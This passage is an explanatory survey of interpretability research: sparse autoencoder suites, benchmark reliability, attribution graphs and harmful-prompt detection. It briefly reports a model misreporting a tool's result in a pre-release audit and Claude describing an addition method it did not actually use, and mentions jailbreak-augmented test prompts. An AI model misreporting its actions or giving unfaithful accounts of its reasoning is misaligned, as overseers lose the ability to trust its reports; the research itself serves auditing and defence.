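The fullest coverage in this line of work came from a one-layer model too simple to deploy, where the largest dictionary preserved 94.5% of the MLP's contribution to prediction. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest dictionary left up to 35% of the variance at one layer unexplained and lacked features for about 40% of London's boroughs. Templeton and colleagues call their set of features incomplete and say they lack rigorous ways to check whether it captures the model's computations.

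Variance explained does not show how many features a dictionary has missed. Of the four autoencoder designs that explained 71% of the variance in artificial data, three found less than a tenth of the features. Nobody knows whether the Claude dictionary has missed a similar share, because counting missing features requires a list of the true ones, which exists only for artificial data. The missing features also tend to be rare, so a dictionary is especially likely to leave out a dangerous capability that the training text seldom mentions.

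## Gemma Scope and the other open suites

Anthropic and OpenAI trained their largest dictionaries on private models, so outside researchers could read about the latents but not experiment with them. On 31 July 2024 Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope, a free suite of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 language models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that followed in August, explains that probes and steering vectors take little compute, but SAEs take so much to train that they limit what researchers outside industry can attempt.

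### The first suite

Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in every layer of the Gemma 2 models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters: the attention output (attention moves information between tokens), the MLP output, and the residual stream after both. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the suite covers only the residual stream, at three of 46 layers. The dictionaries have about 16,000 to 1 million latents, and each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

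Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total. Counting the versions with different levels of sparsity, there are over 2,000. Lieberum and colleagues caution that many latents probably overlap, so 30 million is not an estimate of how many features the models have.

The SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU. If z is the encoder's reading for a latent and θ is a positive threshold that training sets separately for each latent, then

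JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

The loss penalizes the *number* of active latents instead of the sum of their values, which removes the shrinkage described earlier. For the latent that has to reproduce the number 2, with a penalty of 1 for being active, the loss is now (2 − x)² + 1. This is smallest at x = 2, whereas the loss with the older penalty was smallest at x = 1.5. The new penalty does not prevent absorption, because on a token with the Arabic prefix an accurate pair of latents counts as two and the merged latent counts as one, so training still favours the merged one.

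Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computing power for Gemma Scope as went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), compares it instead with Gemma 2 9B, at about 15% of that model's training computing power. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Eight billion activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. Storing them for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

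Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs by putting their reconstructions into the running model and measuring how much worse it predicted text. Reconstructions of the residual stream hurt predictions most, probably because all later layers depend on it. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. The team suspects they did poorly on Europarl because their training text was mainly English. If so, what an SAE misses depends on its training text as well as its size.

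Lieberum and colleagues say they released Gemma Scope to help other researchers advance interpretability and use it to make models safer. They hope it could eventually help to fix hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prevent deception by autonomous agents. They do not claim to have listed everything the models represent. Their open problems include whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model, how much SAEs miss, and how much those omissions matter in practice.

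### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released the second suite on 19 December 2025. By then its interpretability team had lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs, but it still expected the tools to be useful to others. The announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), describes the suite as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab so far, to the company's knowledge.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
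|---|---|---|
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | Every size |
| Tools besides SAEs | One set of transcoders | Transcoders for every layer, and tools that span several layers |
| Latents per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Activations stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
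| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

Templeton and colleagues suspected that one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet might be spread over several layers, a problem that the tools spanning layers address. A *crosscoder* rebuilds the activations of several layers from one set of latents. A *cross-layer transcoder* imitates the MLPs of all layers together, and each of its latents can contribute to the output of its own layer and later ones. Its number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

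In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe switching to the Matryoshka design, which reduces absorption. For the chat models, they adapted the SAEs to replies the models had written, whereas the first suite used ordinary documents in a chat format. They also released versions of some dictionaries trained from different random seeds, so outsiders can check which latents recur.

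Google DeepMind wants researchers to use the second suite to study jailbreaks, audit AI agents, and look for differences between the reasoning a model gives and its internal state. None of these uses requires a complete list of features.

### Llama Scope, SAELens and Neuronpedia

Llama Scope, which Zhengfu He and colleagues released in October 2024, is a similar suite for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Its 256 SAEs cover every layer. Individuals also publish suites. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers SAEs with 49,152 latents per layer for a small Gemma 4 model. Its creator published the SAEs layer by layer as training finished, and the suite has not been peer reviewed.

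Most users reach these suites through SAELens, an open Python library for training and loading SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a website where people can look at latents without writing code. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page lets visitors search latents by label, enter a sentence to see which latents it activates, and steer the model. Much of this depends on labels that language models write. When Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration opened, the site was still generating labels and expected to finish in late January 2026.

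### Examining one prompt

To study how Gemma 2 2B handles a sentence such as "The storm was so bad, it was raining cats & dogs all night," a researcher first chooses an SAE. According to Google's *Gemma Scope* page on Hugging Face, Neuronpedia's demonstration uses one that reads the residual stream at layer 20. It has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 71 are active per token. For the newer suite, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page recommends an SAE with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and medium sparsity for most tasks.

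The researcher loads the SAE with SAELens and runs the sentence through the model, and the encoder turns each token's activation into latent values. About 15 tokens with 71 active latents on each give roughly a thousand values to examine. The researcher sorts them by strength and ignores any on the beginning-of-text marker, because Lieberum and colleagues left it out of the training data. Latents that are active on a large share of all tokens are also seldom informative.

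Next, the researcher looks up the strongest latents on Neuronpedia and reads the texts that activate them. Google DeepMind's announcement shows one such latent, which the company describes as "apparently related to idioms". It is active on "hot" in "hot cakes", "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus", "socks" in a phrase about knocking people's socks off, and "nail" where someone hits the nail on the head.

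The label is a hypothesis, and the researcher has to test it on new sentences. Someone who saw only the first two examples might have called it a latent for comparisons, but the other two make that label unlikely. More idioms should activate the latent, and literal sentences such as "The shelter takes cats and dogs" should not. The most useful tests use close alternatives, such as a proverb or a fresh metaphor. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if its only evidence is texts that activate the latent. They ask for tests on unseen texts, both ones that should activate the latent and ones that should not. For stronger evidence, they ask for tests that distinguish the latent from similar ones.

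The last step is to change the latent and see what happens to the output. An obvious way is to set it to zero, decode, and give the model the result in place of the original activation. But the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so this would also delete everything the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, D holds the latents' directions, and z and z′ are the latent values before and after the edit. If the idiom latent has the value 8, ablating it subtracts 8 times its direction from h and leaves the rest unchanged. Raising the value instead steers the model towards whatever the latent represents. If the label is right and the model uses the latent, ablating it should make the model more likely to continue the sentence as if animals were falling from the sky, while a change of the same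 size in an unrelated direction should not have that effect.

If editing a latent doesn't change the output, the model may still use the latent but have a second route to the same answer. If the output does change, the edit may have activated a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, found by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, in which one direction combined two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the direction passed a signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer, although the unedited model did not produce its answer that way.

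### When a label misleads

*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of absorption making a label wrong. A latent that should represent "words starting with S" may come to represent only short words starting with S. Every text that activates the latent still fits the broader label, so reading more of them will not reveal the mistake. To find it, a researcher has to test the latent on long words starting with S and see that it is inactive.

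They tried to reduce absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...", which breaks up words that often appear together. On Gemma-2-2B, with 20 latents active per token, the absorption score rose from 90.8 to 94.6, where higher means less absorption. With 80 active latents, it fell from 99.0 to 97.3.

Labels can also be too vague. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe tests for "descriptive collision", which occurs when the same explanation fits unrelated latents. An auditor who searches for "deception" could find several latents with similar labels that do different things.

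Checking thousands of labels by hand isn't practical, so Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) automated the check in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each latent, they grouped documents by activation strength, with one more group for documents that did not activate it. A language model saw 10 documents from across the groups and wrote a description of at most 20 words. It then used the description to predict which group each of 50 documents came from. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true groups, so a description that places every document correctly scores 1. They kept latents that scored above 0.7.

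### Who uses the suites

Published research is better evidence of use than download figures, because Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page on Hugging Face has no download count and the files are stored elsewhere. Google DeepMind cites studies that used the first suite to examine hallucinations, uncover secrets a model knows, and train safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) introduces Gemma Scope 2 as background to its study of how further training changes a model, a question on Lieberum and colleagues' list of open problems.

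The suites have also spread beyond alignment research. Dugan and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind, used Gemma Scope to build detectors of AI-written text. Earlier studies had used SAE latents to examine such text, one with GPT-2 Small and another with Gemma-2-2B. Schools, journals and employers act on the results of AI-text detectors, and a person accused of using AI can do little to contest a score that comes without a reason.

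Their simplest version runs the unchanged Gemma Scope SAEs at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and records each latent's highest value in a document. A linear classifier uses these values to decide whether the text is AI-written, and an auditor can read the descriptions of the latents that contributed most. In another version, the researchers first trained the SAEs further on text from the detection task. They compared these detectors with a Gemma model they had fine-tuned for detection and with a classifier that used over 930 grammatical and stylistic features. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts that each detector caught while wrongly flagging 5% of human texts.

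| Detector | Same source as training | New texts (COLING test) | New texts (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and style features | 36.2 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | 98.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| Gemma Scope, all latents | 84.0 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemma Scope, well-described latents only | 75.5 | 61.3 | 78.6 |
| Further-trained SAEs, well-described latents only | 81.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |

The fine-tuned model did best on familiar material but lost much of its accuracy on new texts, where the SAE versions did better. Keeping only well-described latents lowered the unchanged SAEs' score by 20 points on one of the new datasets but hardly lowered the score of the further-trained SAEs.

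These results do not establish that the SAE caused the advantage. Both the SAEs and the model were used unchanged, so part of the gain may come from not fine-tuning the model, and a linear probe on the same activations might have done as well. Dugan and colleagues say that earlier SAE-based classifiers performed only about as well as linear probes, and they treat interpretability as the main benefit. On a set of academic peer reviews, the grammar and style classifier already caught at least 99.7% of AI-written reviews while flagging 1% of human ones, which left almost no room for improvement.

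A text detector also needs a much less complete dictionary than enumerative safety does. If the dictionary lacks a latent for some habit of AI writing, the detector loses a little accuracy, and its designers can measure the loss on labelled texts.

### SAEBench and its reliability

Researchers need a way to compare the quality of the many available dictionaries. SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, became the standard set of tests. Some of its tests detect specific faults such as absorption. Others measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations, or use tasks to estimate its overall quality.

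*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the task-based tests. Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed, so any variation in the scores was noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of s√2. With s estimated from five runs, a difference has to exceed about 2.78 times s√2, or 3.93s, to be reliable at the 95% level.

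| Test | What it measures | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent to detect a property such as language, on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 datasets and with a more careful classifier | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | Whether a language model can use a latent's label to predict when it will be active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
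| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating 10 latents removes a bias, such as a classifier's assumption that doctors are male | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating 50 latents damages a classifier for one profession more than those for others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

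In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. These thresholds also cast doubt on some published improvements. Narayanaswamy and colleagues reported that masking tokens raised the TPP score by 2.3 points out of 100 on Pythia-160M, a small open model. This gain is below Chanin's thresholds of 3.9 to 8.3 points for ablating 500 or 50 latents, though he measured them on a different SAE. Their largest gain in SCR, 11.8 points, is above his thresholds for that test.

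Chanin next ran the tests repeatedly while SAEs were training. With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. SCR scores also fell for two of the four SAEs at the standard setting of 10 latents.

He then used artificial data with 16,384 known features to measure how well each of 35 SAEs recovered them. At the standard setting, TPP scores had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500. SCR also gave a "perfect" SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the trained ones. Sparse probing did better, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9. But with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, so the scores could not separate good SAEs from better ones. Autointerp and RAVEL need real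 language, so Chanin could not check them this way.

His last comparison is closest to what SAE designers do in practice. He trained four slightly different versions of the Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds, and found that only seven of 34 measurements could distinguish the versions from chance variation. On several of the others, a different version scored best with each seed, so a designer who trained each version once would have chosen among them more or less at random.

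Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable test he audited. He compared training runs on only one model, Gemma-2-2B, and other models might behave differently. Four of the seven measurements that worked test only how well the SAE reconstructs activations, which an SAE can do well while missing most of the features.

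## Attribution graphs and the circuit-tracer library

Even a perfect dictionary of features would not be enough for full reverse-engineering, because researchers also need to know how features act on one another. The safety argument in *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, depends on showing that certain features play no part in certain circuits. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these interactions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which latents influenced other latents and the output on one prompt.

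### Replacing the neurons

SAEs are a poor starting point for finding a circuit because each one splits up the activations at only one place in a model. An MLP sits between one layer's latents and the next layer's, and its neurons mix many features together. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP, so its few active latents can replace the neurons in the circuit.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents also write to later layers. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

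a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

E holds the encoder weights and D the decoder weights. Transcoders are trained much like SAEs, except that the target is the real MLP output. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token. Another, for an 18-layer research model, had 10 million.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their latents write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen latents passing along the same information. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other, which Ameisen and colleagues noticed in the longer graph. If the model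 really works that way, the shorter graph is inaccurate.

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's gives a *replacement model*. Its errors build up because each layer works on the slightly wrong results of earlier layers. To correct for this on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token) and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and hold these fixed in the replacement model. They also add *error nodes*, which are the differences between the real MLP output and the transcoder's at every layer and token.

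The corrected model is built to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

### From latents to a graph

Once attention and normalisation are fixed, the only nonlinear step is each latent's threshold, so a latent's value before the threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. The graph has a node for each active latent, input token, error term and likely output token. The edge from a source to a target is the source's value multiplied by a fixed weight, found by tracing backwards from the target through the attention heads and the residual stream.

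As an invented example, suppose a latent for "say Austin" has three inputs. A Texas latent with value 3 and weight 0.6 contributes 1.8, a "say a capital" latent contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and an error node contributes −0.3, for a sum of 2.5. If the threshold is 1, the "say Austin" latent is active. Without the Texas latent, the sum would be 0.7 and the "say Austin" latent would be inactive.

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and convert them to shares. In the example, Texas supplies 1.8 out of 3.1, or 58%, of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output token, the path from Texas through it has a strength of 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29. To add up paths of every length, they put all the shares into a matrix A and compute

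B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A² covers paths with two steps, A³ paths with three, and so on. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and then drops the weakest edges. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and edges by a factor of 500.

A person then has to read the remaining nodes, often hundreds of them. Researchers label the latents and group those with similar roles into *supernodes*. In a prompt where the model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three latents responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for a prompt of only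 tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the latents in one group within that model and checking whether the other groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas.

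In the graph, Dallas latents activated Texas latents, and latents for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. The two paths met at latents for saying "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin, which the researchers call a shortcut.

Researchers tested the graph by setting each group to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group, had little effect on the group for naming a capital, and made the model output the capitals of other states. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

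In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found the latents for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They could also swap in places outside the United States, but some of these needed a stronger intervention.

Memorising the pair "Dallas, Austin" could not produce "Sacramento", so this is good evidence that the model represents the state as a separate step and can use it to find the answer. The experiment does not measure how much of the ordinary answer comes from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut. Some other tests are weaker than they look, because when researchers edit a latent over a range of layers, they hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, which guarantees that latents inside the range will respond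 as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

### Poems, unknown names and sums

The researchers also found mechanisms that could not be inferred from the model's answers alone. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the previous line. After the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the last word. They found such planning latents in about half of the poems they studied, and they do not know whether the model plans only sometimes or the transcoder missed the latents in the other poems.

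The graphs also offer evidence about why models invent facts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for being unable to answer are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. The researchers could make the model claim that Batkin plays chess by activating the latents for a known answer.

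For 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. The tests on this circuit were only partly successful. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

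Addition also showed how unreliable labels can be. Ameisen and colleagues could run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see when each latent was active. From sample texts alone, they had labeled one latent as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expected labels to be worse for subtler subjects such as refusals, where no one can list every case.

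### How often the method works

Without corrections, the replacement model for Anthropic's 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the easy ones. The figure may not hold for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger reconstruction error (21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model).

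Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. They describe their published cases as a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the graphs predict the effects of edits. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. The same edit made in the original model and in the corrected replacement had reasonably similar results one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the results diverged over further layers. Larger dictionaries did somewhat worse, so adding latents did not give a more accurate account of how they interact. This is a problem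 for anyone hoping that scale alone will lead to complete circuits.

### Why attention attends where it does

The largest omission comes from holding the attention patterns fixed. The graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes the answer to the earlier word "Sally" without explaining how the model knew to look there. Asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the model picks B, and the graph traces the answer to the letter B without explaining how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes the graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

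Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a remedy. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying transformed versions of their activations. If each activation is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents, one from each token. The researchers can then list the pairs that raise the score most. For "Aunt Sally", one of these pairs had the same latent, for names of aunts and uncles, at both tokens. When the researchers removed this latent from the "Sally" side of the relevant heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with active latents that mark a correct answer.

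To work out which heads carry each edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream. As a result, the effects that pass through MLPs were no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. The researchers also had no automatic way to find out why a head ignored other tokens competing for its limited attention.

### Missing latents and missing rules

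Error nodes have no inputs, so an attribution graph can't trace a cause back past one. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Explanations are most important to a safety case for unusual inputs like this one, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on them.

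The graphs also include only active latents, although a suppressed latent can decide the outcome. For example, a familiar name suppresses the latents that represent being unable to answer. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, which requires already suspecting what to compare. An auditor who wants to know why a model did *not* refuse may find that the relevant latent is missing from the graph.

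Each graph covers a single prompt, but enumerative safety needs claims that hold for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to derive general rules from the transcoder's weights. The part of the connection between two latents that is the same for every prompt is the dot product of the source's decoder directions, summed over the layers in between, with the target's encoder direction. However, because millions of latents share one residual stream, large connections appear between latents that are never active together, and these connections have no effect. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together removes many of these, but it also hides cases where one latent reliably switches another off.

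They generally found these connections hard to understand, but had some success with addition, where they could restrict the analysis to latents involved in the task. They describe the ideal of circuit research as a set of units and connections that are interpretable and valid on every input, and say their own work falls short of it.

Splitting makes general rules even harder to state. In a set of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no latent was active on all of them. A rule about when the model outputs "during" would have to cover a whole family of latents, and larger transcoders divided that family more finely.

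### The open-source library

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the circuit-tracer library on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it through the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. On Neuronpedia, a user can enter a prompt, receive a graph, group and label its nodes, and see how changing the latents affects the output. The library first supported Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders from Gemma Scope, and Llama 3.2 1B. Later versions added cross-layer transcoders and could handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are small compared with commercial models.

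A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reported that people had made over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. When Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses Texas as an intermediate step, alongside a shortcut. Hanna and Aaron Mueller found latents in a small Llama model that mark the ends of clauses and help it decide how to read fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its own version of the circuit-tracing tools and studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. One of the latents it found promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

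The review describes the mechanisms in these small models as often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also questions whether transcoders find the right description. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but the graphs show lookup tables for particular pairs of digits. A transcoder can match an MLP's outputs while breaking up a smooth shape into many separate latents, and its training does not discourage this.

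The method has continued to spread. Neuronpedia (2026) reports that the group OpenMOSS has added a way to make graphs that include attention, and that the library now supports transcoders trained at Meta. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to image generators, with each graph explaining one latent rather than a whole picture. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) proposes a version that explains how a model produces the signal a linear probe detects. Anthropic has used a graph in a pre-release audit to examine a case where a model misreported a tool's result. Nearly all of this work concerns one behaviour or one prompt at a time, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, considers the method best suited to such cases.

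### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE latents. They were testing the assumption behind all the methods above, that neurons are too tangled to trace directly.

They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong part of the MLP as neurons. An MLP expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the result to the width of the residual stream. The neurons are the positions in the longer list. Earlier work on circuits used the compressed output as its baseline, but individual positions in that output have no special status, just as in the residual stream.

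Arora and colleagues used a standard test of grammar, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They scored each candidate part of the model by its effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-scoring parts, and replaced all the others with their average values. If m is the model's preference for the right verb, the *faithfulness* of a circuit C is

[m(C) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

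so a circuit that does the whole job scores 1. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same fraction should fall to 0.

Circuits built from neurons in the long list were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the compressed output. A better method for scoring neurons, which holds attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed much as Ameisen and colleagues do, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both measures. The researchers report that further tests on two Gemma 2 models support the same conclusion.

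They also repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method picked out 257 neurons, of which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

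Neurons need no training, so if they work well enough for attribution graphs, researchers can avoid a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one high-end graphics processor for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for the 9B model. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so they leave no reconstruction error, and a graph built from them has no error nodes for the MLPs.

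Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that graphs of raw neurons would still yield useful insights, but they also found that transcoders beat neurons on every measure they tried, including how well a language model could interpret the units. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison used neurons with their weaker activations set to zero, and that Ameisen and colleagues never reported the simplest alternative, running the same tracing method on unmodified neurons.

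Their own evidence does not settle the matter either. The grammar test compares neurons with SAE latents but not with cross-layer transcoders, and a small circuit is not necessarily readable. In the Dallas example, an automated system wrote the neuron descriptions, and the researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand. One "say Austin" neuron has a description about words ending in "un", and one Dallas neuron responds mainly to Houston. Such neurons can help explain one answer, but a claim about every input would need to account for everything else they respond to.

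For someone studying a particular behaviour, the result is a strong reason to try neurons before training a transcoder, and Arora and colleagues ask that new dictionary methods include neurons as a baseline. The result is less helpful for finding complete circuits. Like transcoder graphs, neuron graphs hold attention fixed and describe particular inputs, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by training weight-sparse models, which have simpler circuits.

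## Sparse autoencoders against simple probes, and OpenAI's persona latent

Many safety tasks do not require finding a circuit of latents or neurons. A company may only want to detect when a user is asking for help with a crime, or to stop a model from discussing some subject. The target of such a task is known in advance, so researchers can compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods trained directly on that target. Several groups did so in 2025, and the simpler methods mostly performed better. That same year, OpenAI had more success using a sparse autoencoder on a problem where nobody knew what to look for.

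### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an experiment to test whether SAEs deserved the effort that the team and others had put into them. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help doing harm, even when a jailbreak worked and the model did not refuse.

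The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and placed some harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. The final dataset had 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation.

Users keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a useful detector has to work on prompts unlike those it was trained on. The team built a second test set of 3,850 prompts from other sources, with tricks that were missing from the training data. For example, the innocent tasks in the training data included counting words, while those in the second set included repeating the text in capitals and listing synonyms.

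The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

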